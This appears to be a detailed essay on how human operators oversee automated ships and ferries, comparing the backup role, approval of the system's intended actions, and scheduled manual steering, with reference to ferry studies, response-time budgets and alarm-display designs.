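# The human operator of an automated vessel: backup, approver of the system's intentions, or regular manual controller

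## How operators of automated vessels came to be treated as a backup

An automated vessel is a ship or ferry whose control system does part of the work that a crew would otherwise do, such as holding a course, keeping to a timetable or coming alongside a quay. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for safety at sea, calls the more advanced examples maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), and in May 2026 it adopted a non-mandatory safety code for them. *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* uses "autonomous" for everything from software that combines sensor readings to computers that make decisions. Almost every vessel in that range still depends on an operator, a person on board or ashore who is responsible for watching or controlling it.

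Designers have mostly treated the operator of an automated vessel as a backup who acts only when the system fails or requests help. Critics say that operators in this role get bored, lose practice and are poorly prepared to act when they must. They propose that the system display what it intends to do, so that the operator can approve it or stop it, and that the operator steer by hand at scheduled times, remotely if working ashore.

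### One crossing

*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues, 2022) describes the job in detail. Veitch recorded a regular crossing from the bridge of a Norwegian car ferry, given the pseudonym *Korsvika* to protect the crew's anonymity. The ferry is 140 metres long, carries almost 600 passengers and 200 cars, and crosses in under 45 minutes. A captain and a chief mate relieve each other through a working day of ten and a half hours. The owner requires two people on the bridge at all times, so when the captain or mate is off, a bosun who otherwise works on the car deck serves as lookout.

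Once the cars are aboard and the ramp is up, the navigator either steers out with the thruster handles or presses a button to let the automatic docking system do it, which the crew do on 50–70% of voyages. The navigator then reports to the traffic centre ashore and looks out for small pleasure boats, which the centre usually cannot detect. When the vessel is clear of the dock, the navigator presses "AUTO CROSS" and the thruster handles start moving by themselves. The captain sits back and looks out of the window, occasionally glancing at the radar and the electronic chart.

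The captain still has to pay attention, because the system cannot detect or avoid other craft. When the ferry has to give way under the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, the captain presses "MANUAL", pulls back the thruster, lets the other ship cross ahead and presses "AUTO CROSS" again. Near the far quay, a loud beep and a recorded voice signal that docking is about to start. The captain presses "AUTO DOCK" and the ferry berths itself. If nobody presses the button, the ferry stops some distance from the quay and holds its position. On a quiet day, the captain can complete the crossing with about three button presses.

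Crews also find their own uses for these systems. For *Adopt or adapt?* (2023), Aalberg, Wahl and Lamvik spent nine days on six Norwegian ferries with automatic crossing and docking and interviewed 33 crew members, 19 of them bridge officers. As these ferries approach the dock, a series of alarms prompts the navigator to take over or engage automatic docking. One captain let three or four alarms go by before taking the controls, because the ferry then glided in better. Several crews had discovered that if they ignored the alarms altogether, the ferry would go into its fail-safe standstill. This was a convenient way to wait in a queue for the quay and freed them to keep a lookout, though no manual described it. Because crews sometimes ignore alarms on purpose, an unanswered alarm is poor evidence that the operator has missed it.

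### From captain to button-presser

Veitch, Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *From captain to button-presser*, interviewed five operators on ferries that had recently received automated navigation. They analysed the interview text quantitatively and with grounded theory, a method in which researchers develop categories from what people tell them. The operators perceived a shift towards a backup role as the machine gained agency. They pressed buttons to start the automation and stepped in to stop it when things went wrong. Veitch and colleagues link this shift to boredom, deskilling, stretched resources and damage to what they call "organizational harmony". They group the effects into those on the tasks themselves, the interaction with the computer and the organisation around both, and note that the harms run counter to the automation's purpose of improving performance and safety.

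The *Korsvika* study also draws on five navigators, three from that ferry and two from another. They are probably the same five people as in the other paper, so it is safer to count the two papers as one piece of evidence. A navigator with the pseudonym Robin described the change by saying, "We are the backup if something happens." Another, Henrik, had gone "from being the one who performs something to just monitoring something". Only two of the five used the word "backup"; the researchers applied it to the others because their descriptions were similar. One of those others, Ola, thought the job had not changed, except that "in auto you can sit back and let the system do it".

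Evidence from five people on Norwegian ferries is enough to show that the job has these effects on some operators, but not how common the effects are. Nobody measured whether bored navigators were slower or worse at the job.

For the same study, Veitch and colleagues also interviewed nine designers and researchers working on automated ships, whose answers help to explain where the role came from. Their goals were mainly smaller crews relative to payload and central management of staff and vessels. One summed up the problem as "moving work farther from the pointy end to more distributed locations", the pointy end being where the hazardous work happens. Four of the nine spoke of keeping the operator "in the loop", meaning ready to take over from the automation. The navigators, who did that work, called it being the backup. The backup role looks like a by-product of the designers' goals. The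 navigators no longer steered but were still responsible, and most of their remaining work was waiting.

### The job moves ashore

A remote operation centre is a control room on land from which operators monitor one or more vessels and control them when needed. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager et al., 2025) takes its definition from ISO/TS 23860, the international technical specification that sets the vocabulary for autonomous ships and describes how the ship, the centre and their support services relate to one another.

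Thomas Porathe worked on MUNIN, one of the first autonomous-ship projects, between 2013 and 2015. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) describes the operator ashore as the captain, who plans the voyage, uploads it to the ship, monitors progress, and can send a new plan or change course and speed directly. Under automatic control, the ship's system decides, informs the operator and acts. Porathe thinks a mature system must work this way 99% of the time. Under goal-based control, the operator sets a heading and a speed, or drags a waypoint across the chart, and the system works out the thrust. The operator also has a joystick for emergencies. "Steering by hand" from land can therefore mean setting a heading, dragging a waypoint or using a joystick, and an operator who practises setting headings does not practise working the thruster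 handles as a navigator does.

Operators kept the backup role when they moved ashore. Veitch, Kaland and Alsos (2021) write in *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy* that the shore centre serves "predominantly a back-up role" in current plans for unmanned ships. When the ship's system cannot solve a navigation problem, the ship goes into a fail-safe state, and the operators ashore resolve the problem and return the ship to automatic control.

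Veitch and colleagues also reproduce a scale of eight levels of ship autonomy that the Norwegian researcher Ørnulf Rødseth proposed in 2017. At the first level, the crew steer without help. At the second, they receive advice and decide for themselves, and at the third, the ship runs automatically under their continuous supervision. The higher levels move supervision ashore and reduce it, until at the eighth nobody supervises at all. The scale sorts ships mainly by where the people are and how closely they watch. It does not distinguish a ship that waits for the operator's approval from one that goes ahead unless the operator objects. A designer who worked from this scale would decide how closely the operator watches, but could easily overlook whether the operator has a say before the ship acts.

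There is also a commercial reason to treat the operator as a backup. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries*, Park, Johnsen and colleagues (2025) trace the demand for a remote operation centre to the 2023 launch in Stockholm of MF *Estelle*, which they describe as the first commercial autonomous passenger ferry. The centre would let fewer people supervise more vessels, and an operator watching several vessels can hardly steer them all.

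In *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems*, Veitch and Alsos (2022) reviewed 42 studies of human supervision and control and concluded that operators have an active part in safety "above and beyond a backup role". Much of this literature concerned shore centres that did not yet exist. When Veitch and colleagues did their interviews, no shore centre for highly automated ships was working at full scale, so they used crewed ferries as a stand-in.

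### Bainbridge's ironies

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that dealt largely with industrial process control, describes the problem with the backup role. In her account, the designer sees the operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to remove them from the system, but doesn't know how to automate every task. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, an arbitrary collection that nobody designed as a job and that tends to include the hardest parts. The operator must also monitor the automatic controller, although the designer installed it because it does the work better than the operator.

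Bainbridge argued that skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. She also argued that the operator takes over when something has probably already gone wrong, which calls for unusual actions and therefore more skill than routine operation. Porathe (2021), in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, applies both points to navigators who move ashore. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) notes that her argument covered not only manual skills but also cognitive ones, including those a person needs to work out what has failed.

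The standard example is the crash of Air France flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the automatic flight system handed control to the crew. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The accident report, which Veitch and colleagues quote, listed the absence of any training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause.

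An operator at such a moment lacks situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the vessel, what it means and what is likely to happen next. These three parts come from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, and each can fail separately. An operator may see a radar echo without recognising it as a ferry, or recognise the ferry without foreseeing that it will turn. The operator is also out of the loop, which means no longer following what the system is doing and so being unable to step in quickly. Porathe observes that this may do no harm while the automation performs well, and that anyone who monitors several ships will spend part of the day in that state. Harm comes when the system fails or meets conditions it was not designed for, and the operator does not notice the problem, misreads it or acts too late.

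The two conditions overlap but are not the same. An operator may understand the traffic very well and still not know whether the system is about to turn to avoid it.

Designers rely heavily on concepts such as situation awareness, but navigators apparently do not. Four of the nine designers in the *Korsvika* study brought up situation awareness unprompted, and none of the navigators did. In Robin's example of a takeover, the system was working as designed. In a strong wind the ferry rolls on its automatic track and passengers can fall, so Robin steers by hand, a little north and then a little south, to take the waves at a better angle. Robin took over after imagining what the crossing would be like for the people below. A definition of the backup role that mentions only failures and requests for help does not cover this kind of takeover.

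### Who acts first

To describe the order in which an automated system and its operator act, engineers still use a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Suppose a ship approaches from starboard and the system has worked out a turn to pass behind it. At level five the system needs the operator's approval, so the vessel holds its course until the operator says yes. At level six the vessel turns unless the operator vetoes the turn within a limited time. At level seven the vessel turns and the system then informs the operator. At level ten, the top of the scale, the system acts and ignores the operator.

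Porathe uses the cruise ship *Viking Sky* to show what can go wrong at the upper end. On 23 March 2019 the ship was off an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast in a severe gale, with 1,373 people on board. Sensors registered low lubricating oil in the diesel generators, and the control system shut the generators down to protect them, which left the ship without propulsion. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engine crew restored power roughly half an hour later. In Porathe's reading, the generators were at risk of damage but not about to break down within seconds, and sheltered water was half an hour away. If the system had given the crew the option to defer the shutdown, they could have risked the engines to save the ship. His account draws on an interim investigation report, a civil-protection report and press coverage, so it serves better as an illustration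 than as a finding about the cause.

*Viking Sky* and flight 447 are difficult to account for together when designing a control room. The ship's automation acted without input from people who could have helped, whereas the aircraft's automation stopped acting and left everything to people who were not ready.

### The alternatives reach ships

As a remedy, Veitch and colleagues recommend that the system display its activity, much as a colleague's gaze shows where they are looking. This would help the operator stay in the loop, but it would not by itself give the operator a say in what the system does.

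By 2021, Porathe had proposed a design that does give the operator a say. When an alarm goes off, a screen opens that shows how the system has interpreted the situation and what it plans to do, and counts down to the operator's deadline for deciding. If the operator does nothing, the system takes the action shown. This is close to Sheridan and Verplank's level six. Porathe deliberately avoided level five because communication links drop out and operators can be slow. He wanted the system always to have a plan, and even to start on it while the operator was still reading. The pandemic had prevented him from testing the design on users.

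The idea of scheduled manual control came from a ferry company. In early 2020 *Bastø Fosen VI* left the quay at Horten, crossed the Oslo fjord and docked at Moss at the press of a button, with a full crew on the bridge. *First adaptive transit on Bastø Fosen VI*, the announcement by the equipment maker Kongsberg, said the ferry company's procedures would require staff to make regular manual transits to maintain their manoeuvring skills. The crew of the *Korsvika* likewise steered by hand at least twice a shift, and their procedures came to include this. In both cases the person practising was on board and could look out of a window. Practising from a control room on land would extend the idea, but neither ferry tested this.

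That leaves three arrangements to compare. In the backup role, the system runs the vessel and the operator steps in when it fails or requests help. Under approval, the system displays each intended action beforehand. With approval by consent, it acts only after the operator says yes, and with approval by veto, it acts after a set time unless the operator stops it. Under scheduled manual control, the operator steers by hand in planned periods although the system could do the work. The backup role and approval cannot both apply to the same decision, because only the backup role lets the system act before the operator has had a chance to respond. Scheduled manual control only determines how the operator spends certain hours, so an owner can add it to either of the others. The *Korsvika* already mixes all three. Its captain is a backup in mid-fjord, consents to docking by pressing a button, which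 the ferry requires before it will berth itself, and steers by hand a couple of times a shift to stay in practice.

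## The case for keeping the operator as a backup

The argument for the backup role starts from the fact that very little happens on most ocean voyages. Rødseth notes in *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* that a merchant ship may be at sea for weeks, with long stretches that give a remote operator nothing to respond to. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) argue that nobody should have to watch a single ship continuously during these stretches, because people who do so lose track of the situation. They would have the system alert the operator when it needs attention and leave the operator free for other work until then. They largely accept the complaint, made by critics of the backup role, that monitoring dulls people, and they conclude that operators should monitor less.

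Owners also have trouble finding and paying crews. *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels* attributes the future need for autonomous vessels to the need for skilled people and the cost of running conventional ships. A Leiden University thesis, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, repeats a forecast that recruiting for long voyages will get harder. It also cites a 2017 analysis by Kretschmann and colleagues, who found that crew savings alone would not justify an autonomous vessel. The larger gain comes from designing the ship for cargo, without living quarters or life support. An owner who keeps the backup on board gives up most of that gain.

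Links to shore can fail, so Porathe wants an unmanned ship to be able to find a solution by itself. Once an owner has paid for that ability, having an operator approve routine manoeuvres while the link is working looks like an unnecessary expense.

Approving requests also takes up the operator's attention. MUNIN's planners envisaged one operator overseeing up to six ships in open water. If each of six ships needed an approval every ten minutes, the operator would get a request every 100 seconds on average, each concerning a different ship in different traffic. With a mature system, the operator would approve nearly all of them, and a request that needed more thought would look much like the rest.

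Rødseth and Wennersberg think ships are unlikely to become fully autonomous, partly because the law will still require a captain somewhere and partly because owners will want some control over such valuable property. They add that if a shore centre is staffed anyway, leaving the hardest situations to its staff is usually cheaper than automating everything.

### Constrained autonomy

Bainbridge objected that operators are left with whatever tasks the designer could not automate. Constrained autonomy, which Rødseth set out for ships in the 2018 paper, instead divides the work explicitly between the operator and the automation. Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020) explain how to draw up this division in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*.

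The designer first defines the operational envelope, meaning the conditions in which the vessel may operate and who or what handles each task in them. To do this, the designer lists the states the ship can be in and the events that can occur in each. For example, "following the planned track in good visibility" is a state, and "another ship is going to pass within a nautical mile" is an event. For each pair of state and event, the designer specifies a task and assigns it to the system or the operator.

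In some situations, such as a crowded strait, nobody can tell in advance whether the system will find a way through. Fjørtoft and Rødseth require the designer to settle these cases beforehand, either by giving the system a fixed time to solve the problem before it must alert the operator or by having the operator supervise from the start. The designer can then calculate how much time the operator has to respond in every state. Testing also becomes easier, because it is clear which cases the system must handle alone.

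The autonomy is "constrained" because the system runs unsupervised in fewer conditions than it can technically handle. Rødseth and Wennersberg illustrate this with an ordinary autopilot. It can hold a course among other ships, but somebody has to keep checking that the course is safe. If the owner connects an anti-collision radar that sounds an alarm well before any dangerous approach, the operator can leave the autopilot alone until the alarm sounds, even though the autopilot does the same job as before.

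The system therefore has to detect its limits before it reaches them, because an alarm at the moment when it can no longer cope is too late for an operator who was doing something else. Rødseth and Wennersberg keep the operator in charge and attentive where the system can still steer but cannot guarantee an early warning. Constrained autonomy limits watchkeeping to the parts of the voyage where warnings are unreliable, but on a short coastal route that could be most of them.

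### How early is early enough?

Two durations decide whether the operator may turn away. The maximum response time, R, runs from the alert until the operator can give the correct response, including the time needed to reach the controls and understand what is going on. The response deadline, D, runs from the moment the system detects a possible problem until it must start a fallback, and marks the latest moment at which the operator's answer can still be of use. Constrained autonomy is only acceptable when

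D > R

To find D, the designer traces every sequence of states that leads from the present one to a fallback, adds up the shortest time the ship could spend in each, and takes the smallest total:

D = the minimum, over all such sequences, of (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

Rødseth and Wennersberg define D slightly differently, as how far ahead the system can reliably predict that it will not need the operator, but the inequality is the same.

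R depends mainly on what the operator was doing beforehand. Fjørtoft and Rødseth offer these figures, based on experience from conventional shipping, as indications only:

| Operator's situation when the alert comes | Example maximum response time |
|---|---|
| Steering the ship | 0 |
| Overseeing the automation | under 10 seconds |
| At the controls, doing other work | under 120 seconds |
| In a remote operation centre, busy with other tasks | under 120 seconds |
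| Elsewhere on board, possibly asleep | under 10 minutes |

Suppose two ships approach each other head-on at 15 knots each, and the automated one must begin its fallback when the other is 3 nautical miles away. The gap closes at 30 knots, or half a mile per minute. If the system recognises the problem at 10 miles, D is (10 − 3) ÷ 0.5, or 14 minutes. This is ample for an operator ashore and enough for a crew member who needs 10 minutes to get out of bed and take charge. But Rødseth and Wennersberg allow 20 minutes for a sleeping crew with no backup ashore, which would require the system to recognise the problem at more than 13 miles.

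Now suppose heavy rain hides the other ship until it is 4 miles away, which reduces D to 2 minutes. An operator ashore still meets the condition if they need less than a minute, but not if they may need the full 120 seconds, so whether the ship is acceptable in this rain depends on which estimate the designer picks. Rødseth and Wennersberg think less than a minute is very likely, but they present this as their opinion and base it partly on experiments with car drivers.

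There is some evidence on how quickly a backup who is on board could respond, though it comes from recollections rather than measurements. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation when a junior officer calls. The average was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes otherwise. The slowest answers were 10 and 30 minutes. Since R is a maximum, the slow answers matter more than the averages, and a designer who used three minutes would be planning only for the typical case.

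Even people who work with the scheme can state it in a form that does not guarantee safety. *MASS operations in port calls* (Braga and Fjørtoft, 2025) gives an example of normal operation in which the response time is under 20 seconds and the deadline is under 30. Because both are upper limits, a response time of 15 seconds and a deadline of 10 would satisfy them, although the operator would respond too late. The rule needs a minimum deadline based on the response time.

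### When nobody answers

If the deadline passes without a response, the vessel goes to a minimum risk condition, the safest state it can reach by itself when normal operation cannot continue. It does the same if a failure occurs that the designers did not anticipate or the weather goes beyond the envelope. Fjørtoft and Rødseth cite Inagaki and Sheridan, who argued that the definition of "conditional automation" in the standard levels of driving automation should explicitly say that the vehicle will do this if the driver fails to respond. Without such a provision, the design depends on someone always responding.

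The right fallback condition depends on where the ship is. Under MUNIN's rule, a ship that lost contact should stop, but Porathe points out that stopping is not always wise. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, the ship might as well keep going for a while and wait for the link to return. In a busy lane in the English Channel, it could check for ships coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the lane, and then hover or anchor while broadcasting recorded messages and hoisting the proper signals, but this is fairly demanding seamanship for a system with no other options left.

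Rødseth's 2018 paper describes two levels of fallback, following guidelines from the classification society DNV GL. At the milder level, some of the ship's systems still work and the ship may recover, but it may not be able to stay in that state for long. The last resort is a basic measure, such as dropping anchor or shutting down propulsion, that the ship can sustain until help arrives. Rødseth and Wennersberg prefer "fallback" to "minimum risk condition" because the state only has to avoid intolerable risk and generally won't have the lowest risk possible. The generator shutdown on the *Viking Sky* shows why the distinction matters.

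### Scheduling how ready the operator must be

Designers can raise D by giving the system better sensors or keeping the ship out of heavy traffic. They can also control R by deciding in advance how ready each operator must be, in grades that Porathe calls operator readiness levels. An operator may need "six seconds or six minutes", depending on how complex the situation is and how far out of the loop the operator is. Someone who has been following an encounter may need only seconds, while someone who has been busy with another ship will more likely need minutes.

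In Porathe's scheme, each level has a maximum response time, and planners assign operators to different levels over the working day. An operator might watch several ships on the open ocean for part of a shift, then fewer in a congested area, and probably just one while it moors. How many ships one person can handle is a separate problem, but planners can make most of the schedule in advance because they know the geography and normal traffic patterns. Mixing port entrances and narrow passages with quiet stretches also varies the operator's day, which partly answers the complaint about boredom.

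The ship's system receives the operator's current readiness level and adjusts the timing of its alerts to match. In the head-on encounter above, an operator at the six-minute level needs the alert when the other ship is more than 6 miles away, while an operator at the six-second level could receive it just outside 3 miles. If the system cannot give six minutes' warning in the current visibility, the centre has to move someone to a higher level of readiness or the ship has to slow down.

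Porathe adds that the automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared operator. Readiness levels make this less likely but cannot rule it out, because a roster records only how quickly operators are supposed to respond. Experiments have to test whether they actually respond that quickly.

### An ore carrier with an empty bridge

In June 2026, four companies agreed to study a version of the backup role for one of Polaris Shipping's very large ore carriers in the 325,000-tonne class. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a plan to leave the bridge empty during deep-sea passages, but only under defined low-risk conditions. Polaris chose this class because its ships spend so much time on the open ocean.

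Polaris will supply data from its crews' work, including human response times. Avikus, which makes autonomous navigation systems, will define how its system should operate and what it must be able to do. The shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will work out changes to the ship's design, and the classification society ABS will review the concept's safety and check for conflicts with current rules. A Polaris executive said the company wants to use operational data to set a numerical boundary between human and automated operation. Polaris intends to replace an assumed R with one based on data from its own ships.

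Wróbel and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to the unattended engine room, where the duty engineer can rest in a cabin until an alarm sounds. The precedent is encouraging, but an engineer called to a stopped pump does not usually have to avoid an approaching ship. A captain called to an empty bridge would also have no officer to explain the situation. In the survey, 27 of 37 captains rated the handover from the officer as effective in their most stressful call, while only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms.

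The companies expect the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping on the market. So far it is a concept study whose main product will be a technical publication. Other projects have also been slow to remove their crews. Braga and Fjørtoft noted in 2025 that the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and the two ASKO ferries on the Oslo fjord still had crews on board.

### Something to do while the operator gets oriented

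After alerting the operator, the vessel must act until the operator takes over, and stopping or holding its course may be the wrong choice. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built to choose a better action. The work is based on the draft MASS Code, which requires a ship that leaves its operational envelope to enter a predefined fallback state, notify the operator and allow an immediate override.

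The system uses a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. When an alert comes, separate software takes one image from the forward camera, identifies the water in it, and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that keep clear of everything else. The model receives the image with the paths numbered and picks one, or picks zero to hold position. The vessel then follows the chosen path at one knot until the operator takes the joystick or the alert clears. If the model times out or gives an unusable answer, the vessel holds position. The model does not change the voyage plan and cannot create its own route.

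Such a model may be able to infer what a hazard means. Ordinary collision avoidance can steer around a buoy, but it does not infer from a flag on the buoy that divers are in the water. The researchers collected 40 harbour scenes, ten for each of four types: a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They used an image generator to add the fires and signs to real photographs. For each scene, at least 11 people marked every path they found acceptable and the one they thought best.

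The best model, with a majority vote over three attempts, chose an acceptable action in 68% of the scenes. In almost a third, it chose an action that the raters did not collectively accept. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of the scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50%. The model is likely, but not certain, to be better than these simple rules, because the margins of error overlap with only 40 scenes.

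For the fire scenes, the researchers measured distances in simulation. After a minute on the chosen path, the vessel was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire, with results ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. Keeping its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer, and holding position would have left the distance unchanged. The gain over holding position was modest, though at one knot the vessel could not have gone far in any direction in that time.

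Speed is also a problem. The model that made the best choices took about 16 seconds to answer. One that took under 7 seconds made acceptable choices in 60% of the scenes. In five runs on the water with the research vessel *milliAmpere*, the researchers used a slower model, which took around 30 seconds, because it was good at recognising diver's flags. Every step worked, from the alert to the manoeuvre to an operator ashore taking the joystick, but 30 seconds would use up the entire deadline in Braga and Fjørtoft's example. The experiments also assumed a vessel starting from rest, whereas an ore carrier at sea would already be moving. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be faster and better.

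Even so, the experiment strengthens the case for the backup role. A sensible manoeuvre while waiting for the operator can delay the danger and give the operator more time. This in effect raises D without changing anything about the operator.

### Failures that trigger no call

All of this depends on the alert, which the researchers triggered by hand in the five runs on the water. They tested an automatic monitor separately on a small scale. But the system that chooses the manoeuvre starts only after something else raises the alarm, and the researchers leave missed and late alarms outside its scope. The models' errors give some idea of how hard detection is. The models were good at recognising fires and signs, which are large and obvious, but much worse with diver's flags and people in the water, which they often missed or mistook for buoys.

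Porathe pointed out in 2021 that if the system has not detected a problem, it will give no warning. If it misdiagnoses the problem, the operator loses time reading irrelevant information on the screen. Satisfying D > R does not prevent either failure, because D starts only when the system detects something. In the head-on encounter, if the system classifies the other ship as rain clutter until the ship is 3.5 miles away, the operator has one minute instead of fourteen. If the system never recognises the ship, it never alerts the operator, even though the design still satisfies D > R on paper.

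An operator who was watching might have noticed the problem. Constrained autonomy is deliberately designed without that constant watch, because its main benefit is that the operator can do other things. When strong wind made the ferry navigator Robin take over, a backup operator ashore who was busy with another vessel would not have received an alarm or felt the ferry roll.

Supporters can reply that a bored person watching a reliable system is also poor at spotting problems, and that the remedy is to use a backup operator only where detection is easy. This is a good answer for an ore carrier in mid-ocean, where other ships are few, large and visible on radar from far away, but it is much less convincing for a ferry crossing a fjord full of small pleasure boats.

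## The case for having the operator approve what the system intends to do

A backup operator usually learns of a problem from an alarm. Supporters of approval want the operator involved earlier, after the system has planned a manoeuvre but before the vessel begins it. The operator compares the intended track with the radar and the chart, then approves or rejects the manoeuvre.

Suppose a tug is towing a barge across the vessel's path at night. The system classifies them as two unrelated vessels and plans to pass between them. An operator acting as backup would get no alarm, because the system calculates that the gap is safe. An operator who has to approve the plan can see that the track crosses the towline and stop the manoeuvre while the tug is still miles away. This works only if the operator checks the proposal, which is far from certain.

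Approval helps less when the system has missed a ship, because the system won't plan a turn to avoid that ship and so won't request approval. The operator would get a chance to object only if the system also needed approval to hold its course. For instance, it could display "hold course for 20 minutes, no traffic" next to the raw radar picture at the start of each leg.

Approval requests also keep the operator informed. To answer one about a ship on the port bow, the operator must find that ship and work out where it is going. After several requests, the operator should have a fair idea of the traffic and of how the system tends to respond to it. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) cites evidence that operators become more stressed and make worse decisions when their picture of a situation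 differs from the system's. A request can expose such a difference while there is still time to resolve it. The review, which covers 100 studies, also found that unsafe actions by operators cluster in handovers and emergencies. Approval avoids some handovers because the system keeps steering when the operator makes a decision.

The last argument is that approval keeps authority with the operator. Porathe regards it as legally important that the shore centre is in constant control of the ship, with the operator as captain. An operator who learns of a turn only afterwards is hard to describe as in control of it. Zhang and colleagues add that accountability becomes difficult when the people responsible cannot understand or explain the automation's decisions. Approval leaves a record of who accepted each manoeuvre and what they could see at the time. Operators may not welcome this, since the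 record could also be used to hold them responsible for a fault they had little chance of spotting.

### When silence means no, and when it means yes

Approval by consent requires the operator to accept a manoeuvre before the system carries it out, while approval by veto lets the system proceed unless the operator objects. The two work almost identically while the operator is alert and answers promptly, but they differ when the operator is late, busy with another ship or cut off.

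The choice between requiring the operator's approval and giving the operator a veto depends on whether it is more dangerous for the vessel to act without approval or not to act at all. A ferry ready to leave a quay is safe where it is, so it can wait for approval. A ship with another ship dead ahead cannot wait indefinitely, so it is safer for the system to act unless the operator vetoes the action.

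Consent also takes more of the operator's time than a veto, because every proposal needs an answer. But each answer shows that somebody was at the desk. If a veto period passes without an objection, the operator may have agreed, still been reading or left the room.

Some scales for classifying automated ships contain this distinction. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, by Lynch, Banks and colleagues, reproduces six levels of control that a European Defence Agency group defined and Maritime UK, an industry body, published in 2020. At level two, "directed", the vessel may suggest actions but acts only if the operator commands or permits it. At level three, "delegated", the vessel declares its intention and acts unless the operator vetoes it within a certain time. At level four, "monitored", the vessel acts first and reports afterwards.

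The IMO's four degrees of autonomy include neither form. They classify ships by whether crew are aboard and whether the ship is remotely controlled or fully autonomous. An uncrewed ship in the third degree could either need permission before each turn or report its turns afterwards.

The classification society DNV comes closer in *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, which explains the categories behind class notations that took effect in January 2025. With "decision support", the system gives advice and the operator decides whether to act on it. With "supervised autonomy", the system acts without waiting for an acknowledgement, but the operator learns of its intentions in real time and can stop it. The operator has something like a veto, but no guaranteed time to use it. If the intention appears on the screen one second before the rudder moves, the operator can correct the turn but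 has no real chance to prevent it.

| Scale | System waits for a yes | System acts unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| Levels of control in Lynch and colleagues | Level 2, "directed" | Level 3, "delegated" |
| DNV | Nearest is "decision support" | Nearest is "supervised autonomy" |
| IMO degrees of autonomy | No equivalent | No equivalent |

A single label for the whole ship would be too coarse. DNV applies its categories separately to navigation, engineering, safety and operations, and Lynch and colleagues note that a ship may move between levels during a voyage. An owner could require the operator's consent for docking, give the operator a veto over collision avoidance, and let the engines run automatically.

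### One request from start to finish

Porathe's alarm display is the most fully developed design for such a request. It opens when the system detects a problem and counts down to the action the system will take. In the 2023 version's scenario, another ship is approaching on the port bow and should give way.

The request begins when the system detects another ship and predicts that it will come too close. A chime sounds in the control room and the display opens with an orange border, which marks a warning that needs no manual action. An icon shows the type of encounter, with the other ship drawn at the angle a person on the bridge would see.

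The display next shows the system's interpretation of the COLREGs. In Porathe's example, the other ship must give way, so Rule 17 requires the automated ship to keep its course and speed. This lets the other ship predict its movements, but the automated ship may act if the other is clearly failing to give way. The display also shows the weather, partly because in fog Rule 19 applies instead and neither ship has right of way. An operator who knows that the visibility is worse than the system has registered can reject the whole analysis at this point.

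The display then shows the proposed manoeuvre, a round turn to starboard, and a red pie chart that counts down to it. Presumably the ship holds its course for now and turns only if the other vessel fails to give way, but the sketch does not include this condition. A real display would have to include it, because an operator who reads "keep course and speed" beside a countdown to a turn could easily misunderstand what they are approving.

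Porathe's 2021 version illustrates the reasons and alternatives more clearly. A small ferry meets a vessel coming from starboard, which has right of way. A solid green line shows the ferry's chosen path behind the other vessel. Dashed green lines show other paths that comply with the COLREGs, and yellow and red lines show paths that do not. Including the non-compliant paths makes sense because the rules permit ships to depart from them to avoid immediate danger. The chosen path also carries the number 98, which Porathe calls "some kind of certainty index" but does not define. It could refer to the identification of the other vessel, the choice of rule or the chance of passing safely, and an operator would need to know which.

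The operator can respond by letting the countdown run, clicking on another path or, as a last resort, taking manual control with a joystick. The operator can also correct the system's assumptions. If the other ship radios that it will slow down or turn, the operator clicks on that ship's new route and the system plans again. The operator then knows something the system does not, which is a better reason to ask for approval than a general wish to keep people involved.

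An operator who rejects the system's plan has to choose another, because a veto alone would leave the ship on the course that caused the problem. The operator may also be wrong to object. Porathe raises the case of a watch officer who is asleep or drunk while the electronic chart shows the ship heading for a shoal, and asks whether the system should then be able to overrule the officer. He leaves the question open, but a designer has to answer it, because the software must do something when an operator vetoes the turn that would keep the ship off the rocks.

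If the operator doesn't answer, the ship carries out the manoeuvre on the screen, so this is a veto design. The veto is fairly weak in the 2021 version, because the ship may already have started the manoeuvre. Porathe also wants ships under automatic control about 99% of the time and intends the display for the exceptions. His work is useful on how to ask for approval, but he does not propose asking routinely. An operator who saw this display twice a month would gain little of the familiarity with traffic that supporters of approval hope for.

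### The generators that did not ask

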